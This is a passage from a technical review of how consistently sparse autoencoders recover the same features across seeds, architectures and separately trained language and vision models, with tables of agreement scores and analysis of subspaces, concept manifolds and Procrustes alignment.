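| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 12 | 4,096 | Mean similarity 0.81 |
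| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2 | 2,000 | Mean similarity 0.54 |
| Nelson and colleagues | DINOv2 | 4,096 | Mean similarity 0.84 |

Paulo and Belrose found less agreement than Song and colleagues, partly because they counted shared features instead of averaging cosine similarities. A pair with a cosine of 0.65 contributes 0.65 to the average but is not counted as shared. Paulo and Belrose also report an average alignment of 0.72 for features whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 for the rest. At least 42% of features had matchings that agreed, so the overall mean must lie between 0.49 and 0.72. Even on this similar scale, their runs agreed less than those of Song and colleagues.

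Width probably explains some of the rest. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds fell as they added atoms, and their dictionary had twice as many as the one Song and colleagues used. The 30% figure mentioned earlier came from an even wider dictionary, with 131,000 atoms, on Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap fell when they allowed more active features per input. This may be why the two DINOv2 results in the table differ so much. The autoencoders of Fel and colleagues had about 200 features active at once, and those of Nelson and colleagues had 40.

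A simulation by Song and colleagues shows how extra atoms can reduce agreement. They generated data from 80 features and trained autoencoders with 160 atoms. The best-matching 80 atoms had a mean similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77. Both runs had found nearly all the features, but they used their surplus atoms differently. Having too few atoms also reduced agreement. With 80 atoms for 800 features, similarity was 0.75 to the true features and 0.60 between runs, since no run could represent every feature.

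Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases overlap, so training length alone would predict more agreement in their runs, which used 8 billion tokens, than in those of Song and colleagues, which used 500 million. But Song and colleagues tried several settings for each architecture and reported the one with the highest agreement. Their 0.80 shows what careful tuning can achieve, as they intended, but researchers should not expect it from settings chosen for another purpose.

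The two groups also disagree about which architecture is more consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the standard ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse on GPT-2, even at similar sparsity. Fel and colleagues also found ReLU more consistent, with a mean similarity of 0.71 compared with 0.54 for TopK, although their ReLU version reconstructed less accurately.

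Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, mention one suggested explanation for this conflict, that the architectures differ in how many atoms are almost never active. Such atoms receive little training, so they stay close to their random starting points and match poorly with atoms from other runs. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the ReLU autoencoder had many rarely active atoms, which lowered its mean. The result may therefore depend on whether researchers count these atoms. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, treats an atom as alive only if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

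Frequency matters among living features too. For the TopK autoencoder of Song and colleagues, mean similarity rose steadily with how often a feature was active:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Their simulations suggest a reason. When some groups of features were more common than others, the number of atoms representing a group grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4. A group twice as common had about 2.6 times as many atoms, and the rarest groups had too few to represent their features. This is a problem for anyone looking for rare but important features, such as one for deception, because a single run is least reliable for them.

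Training more runs only slowly reduces the share of features found in just one run. Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds and found that about 35% of the features in a given run appeared in none of the other eight. This share seemed to level off above zero as seeds were added, so some features may appear in only one run no matter how many others are trained.

### More data improves agreement after reconstruction has levelled off

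The uniqueness theorems require low reconstruction error, but low error does not show whether features are reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million. The autoencoders use BatchTopK, a variant that limits the average number of active features per input instead of fixing the number for each input.

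By the strict criterion of Paulo and Belrose, the share of features that matched the reference rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. Reconstruction hardly changed. One measure of it is how much of the language model's performance remains when reconstructions replace the activations, on a scale from 0 (activations deleted) to 1 (activations intact). With 16,384 atoms and 80 active features, this score was 0.979 at 5 million tokens, 0.985 at 50 million and 0.987 at 500 million. Stopping training when the score levelled off would have produced an autoencoder that reconstructed activations well but shared few features with the reference.

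Even at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings between the small run and the reference gave the same partner for 67% of features, rising to 83% at 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that recognizable counterparts appear early and that their directions converge later. However, two of the three example pairs they print have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). This would be very unlikely if the starting weights were unrelated, so the runs probably started from the same weights. If so, some of the early agreement could be left over from initialization.

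The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of less data from the disagreement that two 500-million-token runs would show anyway. ReLU autoencoders matched their reference more often, sharing 28% of features at 5 million tokens and 47% at 50 million. This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that ReLU autoencoders depend less on the seed.

### Ordered features and triangular loadings

Since more training alone leaves many features unmatched, several groups have added constraints, most of which have a relative in factor analysis. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, put the atoms in a fixed order. During training they keep only the first ℓ atoms, for varying ℓ, and require a good reconstruction each time. If X holds the inputs, Z the codes and Λ_ℓ deletes all but the first ℓ entries of each code, the loss is

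Σ_ℓ p(ℓ) ‖X − DΛ_ℓZ‖²,

where p(ℓ) is the weight given to each length. Matryoshka autoencoders use the same idea with a few large groups of atoms, whose members remain interchangeable. Wang and colleagues treat every atom as its own group.

The nested reconstruction loss resembles the triangular rule for loadings, because the one-atom reconstruction depends only on the first atom, the two-atom reconstruction on the first two, and so on. For a linear autoencoder with perpendicular atoms and no more atoms than dimensions, minimizing this loss gives the principal components in descending order of variance. This is the factor-analysis rule that ΛᵀΛ be diagonal.

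Fixing the order of atoms in an overcomplete dictionary removes only the least important ambiguity. Wang and colleagues state a theorem that the loss recovers the true atoms in order of frequency if the spark is high enough, but it fails in a simple case. Suppose each input uses one of two perpendicular atoms. Atom 1 is active on 60% of inputs with activation 1, and atom 2 on 40% with activation 10. The loss using only the first atom is 0.4 × 100 = 40 if atom 1 comes first and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if atom 2 does. Minimizing the loss therefore puts the rarer atom first, because the loss depends on activation strength as well as frequency.

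Ordering can still help if it steers training towards better atoms. Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, five of them active at a time:

| Autoencoder | Similarity between runs | Similarity to the true atoms | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.034 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.007 |

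If two learned atoms each have cosine r with the true atom and their errors are perpendicular, the cosine between them is r². The ordered autoencoder's atoms have cosine 0.81 with the true atoms, so unrelated errors would give a cosine of about 0.66 between runs, which is close to the observed agreement. The ordinary runs agree with each other more than with the truth, so they share some errors. Their agreement is therefore not a lower bound on recovery, although Song and colleagues suggest that agreement between runs serves as one in practice.

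The ordered autoencoder may have done better partly because the others were poorly trained. It had the lowest error despite being more constrained, which surprised Wang and colleagues. When they repeated Song and colleagues' simulations, ordering made the order of features more consistent across training runs, but the features themselves agreed about as much as without it, and the error was higher. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 atoms, the ordered autoencoder's early features were more stable than those of Matryoshka autoencoders, but its average stability over all features was lower. The advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features.

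### Atoms made from data points

Fel and colleagues constrain each atom of their archetypal autoencoder to be a weighted average of activation vectors, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, so it lies in the convex hull of the data. For speed, they form these averages from 32,000 k-means cluster centres instead of all the data. A relaxed version lets each atom lie a short distance outside the hull.

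The archetypal constraint's closest relative in factor analysis is the anchor variable, which corresponds here to an input with a single active atom. If codes cannot be negative, that input's activation vector, with the offset removed, points along the atom. When no combination of other atoms gives the same direction, the atom is an edge of the cone that contains the data, and one could read it directly from the data. The archetypal constraint is much weaker. It rules out atoms far from any data, but it doesn't require inputs with a single active atom. Infinitely many dictionaries satisfy it, so it can't make a dictionary unique on its own.

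The reported gain in similarity between runs was still large. On DINOv2, mean similarity was 0.927 for the relaxed archetypal autoencoder and 0.542 for TopK. The two explained almost the same share of the variance, 89.3% and 89.5% respectively.

Brzozowski and Chung argue that this agreement came from the setup. Each atom starts as one of the cluster centres, and all runs use the same centres, so the dictionaries are identical before training begins. The encoder's starting weights and the order of the data did differ between runs, but the ordinary autoencoders also had different starting dictionaries. They distinguish stability, or agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, in which runs that start apart converge, and only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the features.

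They tested for it on Pythia-160M. With shared cluster centres, the distance between two archetypal dictionaries stayed at about zero throughout training. With random starting points, the average atom had a cosine similarity of about 0.65 with its nearest neighbour in the other run after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.83 for ordinary TopK. The constraint slowed convergence. A shared starting point thus works like an arbitrary rule for fixing a rotation, because everyone who adopts it gets the same answer whether or not the data support it.

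Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with the cosine itself. If the activations have a large average that isn't subtracted, atoms made from data points all lean towards it and look similar. Before centring, the average cosine between two cluster centres was 0.36 on Pythia-160M and 0.30 on DINOv2, and after centring it was about zero in both. Fel and colleagues describe standardizing the data, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. In the published figures, a single direction accounts for about a sixth of the total squared length of the archetypal atoms but less than 1% in the TopK dictionary, which also suggests that the archetypal atoms lean towards a common direction. The same effect occurs in factor analysis when all loadings are positive, as with the congruence of 0.84 between "general" and "verbal" ability. However, an offset of this size could not produce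 a similarity of 0.927 by itself, so the shared starting point was probably the larger influence.

Fel and colleagues also tested autoencoders against known objects, without comparing runs. They made collages of four objects, passed them through a vision model, and checked whether some feature indicated each object's presence. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal autoencoder was right 94% of the time and TopK 81%. The constraint may therefore help find real objects, at least when the number of atoms equals the number of objects, as it did here.

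### The identifiable autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK autoencoder. Each is meant to address an assumption of dictionary learning theorems that ordinary autoencoders violate.

This autoencoder allows signed codes by keeping the k entries with the largest absolute values, so one atom can replace an opposing pair, d and −d. This restores the convention of factor analysis, in which a factor takes both positive and negative values and its sign is arbitrary.

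They also turn their measure of approximate RIP, described earlier, into a penalty on overlap between atoms that are likely to be active together. For each input, it equals

(1/2k) Σ (dᵢᵀdⱼ)²,

summed over all ordered pairs of different atoms among the 2k with the strongest responses. It would be zero if these atoms were perpendicular. The nearest classical rule is again the one that makes ΛᵀΛ diagonal, but an overcomplete dictionary can satisfy it only within small groups of atoms.

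The remaining change is a more expressive encoder. Starting from z⁽⁰⁾ = 0, it computes

z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = SignedTopK(Sz⁽ᵗ⁾ + W(x − b))

five times, where S is an additional matrix that the network learns. An ordinary encoder computes each response without knowing which other features are active. The matrix S lets later steps correct for overlaps between them. Factor analysts make a similar correction when they estimate abilities, since the formula for f̂ takes account of the overlap between factors instead of just adding up the relevant test scores.

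All versions had 4,096 atoms and 768 dimensions, and those for Pythia-160M and DINOv2 had 40 active features. The synthetic data came from a dictionary of independent random atoms. "Similarity" below is the mean similarity between matched atoms from two runs, and "overlap" is the overlap of their supports.

| Version | Synthetic similarity | Synthetic overlap | Pythia similarity | Pythia overlap | DINOv2 similarity | DINOv2 overlap |
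|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| Signed codes | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| Signed codes and penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| Signed codes, penalty and expressive encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

On the synthetic data, the complete design is almost perfectly reproducible, and its squared reconstruction error is 0.001, against 0.447 for TopK. But the test put TopK at a disadvantage because the true codes contained as many negative values as positive ones. With nonnegative codes, TopK would have needed 8,192 atoms to represent the 4,096 features, and it had only 4,096. In a simulation by Choi and colleagues with only positive activations, ordinary TopK recovered 3,072 atoms with a mean similarity of 0.98.

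The synthetic task was also easy because its true atoms did not form clusters of similar directions. When Nelson and colleagues repeated it with clustered atoms, which seems more realistic, the complete design reached a similarity of 0.932 and an overlap of 0.873, well ahead of TopK but no longer perfect.

On Pythia, signed codes gave the best agreement. On a typical input, about 31 of the 40 active features had their counterparts active in the other run, compared with about 23 for TopK. Reconstruction error was slightly higher, at 0.177 instead of 0.166. On DINOv2, signed codes barely changed the overlap, so the benefit may depend on how many opposing pairs an ordinary dictionary contains.

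The penalty had its intended effect on the dictionary but didn't consistently make the codes more stable. To isolate the dictionary's effect on the codes, Nelson and colleagues discarded the trained encoder and computed codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm that selects atoms one at a time to fit the input. On Pythia, the penalty raised the support overlap of these codes from 0.398 to 0.472, so it had made the dictionary easier to decode consistently. With the autoencoder's own encoder, overlap fell from 0.631 to 0.526. On DINOv2, the penalty raised overlap with both encoding methods.

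With the expressive encoder, separate runs agreed less on real activations than ordinary TopK runs did. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimization, because reconstruction improved. The size of the added matrix S may also contribute. S has 4,096² entries, about 16.8 million, compared with 3.1 million in W, which gives two runs many more parameters in which to differ.

### Computing each code without a trained encoder

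Results by Choi and colleagues fit this explanation. They also wanted better codes than an ordinary encoder provides, but they removed the encoder altogether. For each input, their method holds the dictionary fixed and solves

minimize ½‖x − Dz − b‖² + λ‖z‖₁ over z ≥ 0.

It then recomputes the sizes of the nonzero entries without the L1 penalty, which would shrink them, and updates the dictionary. An additional penalty keeps atoms that are active together from becoming too similar. The problem for z is convex, so different runs cannot get stuck in inferior local minima, and there are no encoder weights that could depend on the seed.

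Across four settings with vision and language models, this raised the mean similarity of dictionaries by 17.6% and the correlation of activations by 35.9% over the average of six other autoencoders. The gains over the best of the six must be smaller. In 16 simulated settings, with up to 12,288 atoms in 768 dimensions, the method recovered both the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly.

The simulations also show that better codes are not enough when the dictionary is far from the true one. Choi and colleagues recomputed only the codes for trained TopK dictionaries. With 3,072 atoms, where the dictionary was already nearly right, the correlation between learned and true activations rose from 0.86 to 0.95. With 9,216 atoms, where the dictionary's similarity to the true one was only 0.23, the correlation stayed at 0.05. The better codes have to be available during training, while the dictionary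 is still changing.

In these simulations, methods with higher agreement between runs also recovered the true features better. The correlation between agreement and recovery was 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. This supports using agreement as a guide to recovery more strongly than the single small experiment by Song and colleagues, because it covers several methods and sizes. But all the data came from sparse dictionaries with independently chosen features. The archetypal runs with shared starting points also show that a method can score well on agreement without recovering the true features.

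### Downstream scores do not follow stability

If stable features were also better for practical purposes, the versions of the identifiable autoencoder that agree most should do best on other tests. Nelson and colleagues ran four tests from SAEBench, a standard collection, on their Pythia autoencoders:

- Language-model loss is the model's prediction error when reconstructions replace its activations, so lower is better.
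- Sparse probing measures how accurately a few features detect a known concept.
- Spurious correlation removal measures whether setting some features to zero stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue.
- Targeted perturbation measures whether removing the features for one concept leaves classifiers for other concepts unaffected.

| Version | Mean similarity | Language-model loss | Sparse probing | Spurious correlation removal | Targeted perturbation |
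|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 3.974 | 0.909 | 0.381 | 0.043 |
| Signed codes | 0.873 | 4.004 | 0.906 | 0.330 | 0.031 |
| Signed codes and penalty | 0.858 | 4.003 | 0.907 | 0.348 | 0.043 |
| Signed codes, penalty and expressive encoder | 0.797 | 3.906 | 0.908 | 0.293 | 0.044 |

The most stable version, with signed codes alone, came last on three of the four tests and third on the other. The least stable version had the lowest language-model loss and the best score for targeted perturbation, but the worst score for removing spurious correlations. The differences in sparse probing are too small to mean much. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the test for spurious correlations may favour TopK, because the test sets features to zero, and zero clearly means "absent" only if activations cannot be negative.

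## Rotations that remain within subspaces and between models

An atom that has no counterpart in another run may be noise, or it may be one of many possible axes for a subspace that both runs found. Distinguishing these cases requires following individual features across many runs.

### How often a feature reappears

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each had 16,384 atoms and 64 active features per token. They trained all of them on the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. For every feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They divided this count by 95 to estimate the probability that the feature reappears in another run.

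The average was about 0.75, but most features were near one end of the scale. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, with counterparts in at most four of the 95 other runs.

Automatically written descriptions of unstable features mostly concern spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while stable features more often respond to constructions such as "so as to". The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones; "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the descriptions, the language model GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 features as stable or unstable.

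Unstable features also matter less for reconstruction. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Switching off the unstable features only slightly changed the explained variance (the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction accounts for) and the language model's prediction error, while switching off the stable features worsened both much more. These results are averages over all tokens, so they are weak evidence about features that are important on a few rare inputs.

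### What changes the unstable share

The share of unstable features depends strongly on how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. All the autoencoders below have 16,384 atoms and use the same layer of GPT-2. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of k.

| Autoencoder | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
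|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 penalty almost eliminates unstable features but worsens reconstruction. Within TopK, allowing more active features (a larger k) improves reconstruction but makes more features unstable. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorems, whose conditions become harder to meet as k grows. The trade-off also varies by method. JumpReLU matches the explained variance of TopK with 80 active features and has a third as many unstable features, although it uses 93 active features.

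As Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell quickly at first and then levelled off near 8%. Instability also varied across GPT-2's layers, with 22% of features unstable at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10.

They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, so stability depends on something the language model learned. Many features of the random network still received descriptions that predicted their activity well. A readable description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

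Combining runs can also produce a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues collected atoms from several autoencoders, skipping any that had a cosine of at least 0.7 with an atom already in the collection. They kept the 16,384 atoms that reappeared most often and trained this dictionary for about 2 million more tokens. It then reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary autoencoder and scored similarly on SAEBench. During the extra training, some atoms drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that the method needs several trained runs, so it doesn't show that any single training objective could do as well. Because the method selects atoms by how often they reappear, it would also keep a mistake that most runs share.

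### The subspace that unstable features share

Although individual unstable atoms rarely reappear, Gerasimov and colleagues found that together they occupy a similar part of activation space in every run. They measured its size by effective rank. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of the matrix of unstable atoms and pᵢ is σᵢ divided by their sum, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

A set of atoms spread evenly over ten dimensions has an effective rank of 10. The effective rank of the unstable atoms was 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable atoms.

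To compare runs, let the columns of U be the r main directions of the unstable atoms in one run, and let D′ contain the unstable atoms of another. The share of D′ that lies in the first run's subspace is

‖UUᵀD′‖² / ‖D′‖².

The subspace from one run captured the other run's unstable atoms almost as well as its own. Like any projection, this measurement doesn't depend on the choice of axes. A classifier trained to recognize unstable atoms by their direction also worked about as well on a new run as on the original.

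This is good evidence that the unstable atoms are not pure noise, but the subspace is large. An effective rank of 59–65% means roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, and a random subspace with 480 dimensions would capture 63% of the squared length of any set of atoms on average. We therefore learn very little about a feature's meaning from knowing that it lies in such a subspace.

### Twenty features in a plane

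Gerasimov and colleagues tested their explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Each input was the sum of eight features with strength 1. Across seeds, the eighty features reappeared almost every time and closely matched the true ones. Features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

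A free rotation within the plane can't fully explain this result. At the cutoff of 0.7, an atom at a random angle in the plane matches a given atom there about 25% of the time, and at least one of ten such atoms matches it about 95% of the time. If every run had spread many atoms over the plane, nearly all of them would have had counterparts. The runs must have placed very few atoms in the plane, or placed them partly outside it.

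The chance that two random directions match by accident falls quickly with dimension, to below 1% in ten dimensions and about 1 in 5,000 in twenty. So a real feature that almost never reappears in other runs can probably vary within a subspace of more than two or three dimensions, unless those runs place almost no atoms in its subspace.

In this simulation, Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs on which exactly one unstable feature was active and subtracted the contribution of all the other features. The remainder should be close to one of the true features in the plane. Clustering these remainders gave atoms much closer to the true features than those the autoencoder had learned. This shows that an autoencoder can fail to find axes that the data determine. However, the procedure required knowing how many features lay in the plane, and using the improved atoms in the autoencoder didn't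 improve reconstruction.

Gerasimov and colleagues regard the simulation as evidence for a possible mechanism, not as proof that this mechanism produces every unstable feature in a language model. They add that the sizes of the two groups depend on the cutoffs of 0.7 for a match and 5% for instability.

### Concepts that have no axes to find

For some concepts, no particular pair of axes is the right one. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a circle. An idealized version places a day with angle θ at

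x = cos θ · u + sin θ · v,

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length one. We could rotate both directions by any angle α within their plane to get u′ and v′, and then

x = cos(θ − α) · u′ + sin(θ − α) · v′.

The new axes describe the same circle but start the week at a different point.

If the points fill the circle evenly, rotation doesn't change their distribution, so no statistical method could identify a unique pair of axes. The coordinates are far from Gaussian, but the uniqueness theorem for independent component analysis doesn't apply because they depend on each other (when cos θ is 1, sin θ must be 0). With only seven equally spaced points, most rotations do change the distribution, but the kurtosis is still 1.5 in every direction. A sparse autoencoder could then describe the points naturally with seven atoms, one for each day, but these wouldn't be a pair of axes.

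Bhalla and colleagues found other curved arrangements, including a helix for years and a curved surface for colours. When they moved activations step by step along these shapes, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. The model therefore responds to positions along the curve, not just to a few separate directions.

They distinguish several ways an autoencoder can represent such a shape. In capture, a small fixed group of atoms spans the subspace containing the whole curve, and the same atoms are active everywhere on it. In tiling, each atom covers one stretch of the curve. Tiling can become dilution, in which many atoms overlap and no small group is enough to represent the curve. The autoencoders they trained on Llama, which used five designs, mostly showed dilution. On the helix of years, some features responded to the same final digit in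 every decade, while others carried information about the decade.

Many sets of atoms can represent the same curve equally well, which Bhalla and colleagues offer as an explanation for disagreement between runs. For a simple circle, though, the usual matching rule would detect little of this disagreement. Suppose two runs each have seven evenly spaced atoms on the circle, with one run's atoms exactly halfway between the other's. Every atom is then within 26 degrees of a counterpart, a cosine of 0.90, so all fourteen would count as matched. With only four atoms per run, spaced at right angles, every atom still has a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.707, however the two sets are rotated. So a feature can count as stable even when its exact direction is arbitrary, and circles alone are unlikely to explain the features that almost never reappear.

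Bhalla and colleagues found more direct evidence that different autoencoders preserve the same shapes. Across the autoencoders they compared, the atoms aligned only weakly, but the activations for points on a given curve aligned strongly. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, since any autoencoder that reconstructs the curve accurately has to preserve its shape in some form.

### When to report the subspace

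If a feature's atom reappears across runs with a high cosine and is active on the same inputs, it makes sense to report the feature itself. If the atoms change between runs but together span the same small subspace, the subspace is the better unit. We can report quantities that don't depend on the axes, such as how much of an activation lies in the subspace, the distances between points within it, and the order of the days around the circle. We can still define a direction for Wednesday by averaging the activations for Wednesday, because that average doesn't depend on a seed.

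The subspace needs to be small to be useful. A plane in which the days of the week form a circle is a specific finding about a language model, but a region with 450 to 500 effective dimensions probably contains many unrelated concepts. Its reproducibility is worth reporting but doesn't justify giving the region a single label.

To find a small subspace, we also need to know which atoms belong together. The cosines between atoms are a poor guide, because two axes of the same plane can be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues instead used an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if atom i is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

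exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of atoms. The term hᵢ accounts for how often an atom is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two atoms tend to be active together once the others are taken into account, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Strong couplings of either sign can reveal a group, since atoms that tile a curve are rarely active together.

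In a test with features for days, colours and temperatures, the couplings separated the three groups clearly, while cosines did not. The method also found a previously unknown group that tracks uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call it a workaround, because atoms that are involved in several concepts make the groups less distinct.

### Why crowded features are more stable

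Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that crowded features were more likely to reappear across three seeds in TopK autoencoders trained on Pythia-70m. They measured crowding by the mean cosine between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They had expected the opposite result. If unstable features result from a free choice of axes, one might expect them to appear where many atoms point in similar directions.

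If we pick one stable and one unstable feature at random, the stable one is more crowded about 82% of the time. Activation frequency correctly identifies the stable one only 61% of the time, while a combination of six measurements from a single run does so 87% of the time. Once someone has fitted this combination on a model with several runs, researchers could use it to estimate which features are stable without training more autoencoders. A combination fitted on Pythia-70m worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models and somewhat less well on GPT-2.

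A feature in a crowded region could look stable simply because a dense region in another run is likely to contain some atom within the cutoff. Lim and colleagues checked whether matched features were active on the same tokens. The matched features' activations had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches showed almost no correlation, and agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. When they randomly rotated the other run's dictionary, which preserves its density but destroys any real correspondence, crowding predicted matches no better than chance.

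They take the activation test as evidence that reproducible subspaces don't explain their result. The test shows that most matches are more than arbitrary nearby directions, but it concerns features that reappear, while Gerasimov and colleagues were mainly trying to explain those that don't. The two findings are compatible, because atoms in a subspace with hundreds of dimensions can be far apart and have few close neighbours.

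Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run represents with many atoms, and that isolated atoms may be left over from initialization. The second suggestion fits the geometry. In a random dictionary of this size, the mean cosine with the ten nearest neighbours would be only about 0.14, so an atom that has barely moved from its initialization would be both isolated and specific to its seed. Better training might remove the isolated atoms if most of them are left over from initialization, but it would not if they represent a subspace without preferred axes.

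This study trained all seeds on the data in the same order, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so neither study shows whether the stable features would still appear if that order changed.

### Aligning separately trained models

Two autoencoders trained on the same language model describe the same activation space. If we retrain the language model, the space changes, and we have to align the old and new spaces before we can compare features.

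Let the columns of A and B be the activations of two models on the same inputs, with the averages removed. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the orthogonal matrix Q that minimizes

‖QA − B‖².

Because rotation doesn't change the length of A, this is equivalent to maximizing the trace of QABᵀ. The singular value decomposition BAᵀ = USVᵀ splits that matrix into two rotations, U and Vᵀ, with a stretch S between them. The solution keeps the rotations and drops the stretch:

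Q = UVᵀ.

The method requires matching examples from both models and, in its basic form, spaces of equal dimension (*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, 2026).

McCann used Procrustes rotation to compare separately trained copies of two networks: a transformer with 104,000 parameters that checks whether brackets match, and Pythia-70m, for which nine training runs are public. An autoencoder trained on one copy failed on the activations of another. On Pythia, explained variance was negative at every position from the third layer onwards, meaning the autoencoder's reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation. After a rotation estimated from a single batch of data, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 on Pythia and between 0.976 and 0.990 on the small network.

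McCann emphasizes that the eigenvalues of these rotations match those of random ones, but this is weak evidence, because a random reordering of many coordinates also has eigenvalues spread almost evenly around the unit circle. The distance from each rotation to the nearest reordering is more informative. On Pythia it was 29.6, about what a random rotation would give. It would have been zero if the coordinates had only been reordered, and about 22.6 if their signs had also been flipped at random. The models therefore don't share one set of coordinates in a different order.

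In a blog post about this work, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), McCann concludes that separately trained models learn the same features up to a rotation. The recovered reconstruction is weaker support for this than it seems. In the small network, the autoencoder also explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance in Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Such noise has no sparse features, so good reconstruction after a rotation may show only that the rotation aligned the covariances.

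The activations of individual features are a better test. McCann ran the same autoencoder on both copies of Pythia and correlated each feature's activations across tokens. Depending on the position in the network, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, when between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. So the rotation recovers a substantial part of the correspondence, but many features still behave differently.

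Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before any alignment, atoms from autoencoders trained on different copies of Pythia had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 with their best matches. If a random rotation separated the two spaces, the similarity should be around 0.16. Shared starting weights for the autoencoders could explain the high value, but McCann doesn't report whether they were shared.

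McCann tested no model larger than 70 million parameters. McCann says the account would be wrong if rotation didn't improve reconstruction for a pair of models with at least 10 billion parameters. McCann also predicts that steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, should work in another model once rotated.

### Rotations between larger models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) tested rotated steering vectors in 17 language models from five families, with about 1 to 13 billion parameters. It used one vector per word instead of autoencoder features. Each vector is the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce its word. The paper estimated a rotation between two models from 6,000 words and applied it to the vectors of 300 others.

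Murphy and Brostow then added each rotated vector to the second model's activations and measured the effect on the probabilities of 2,499 other words. If the rotated vector for "dog" still represents "dog" in the second model, it should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor", as the model's own vector does. The effects of the rotated vectors and the model's own vectors had a correlation of 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. An unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation's correlations were about 92% as high. When they matched words at random, the correlation disappeared.

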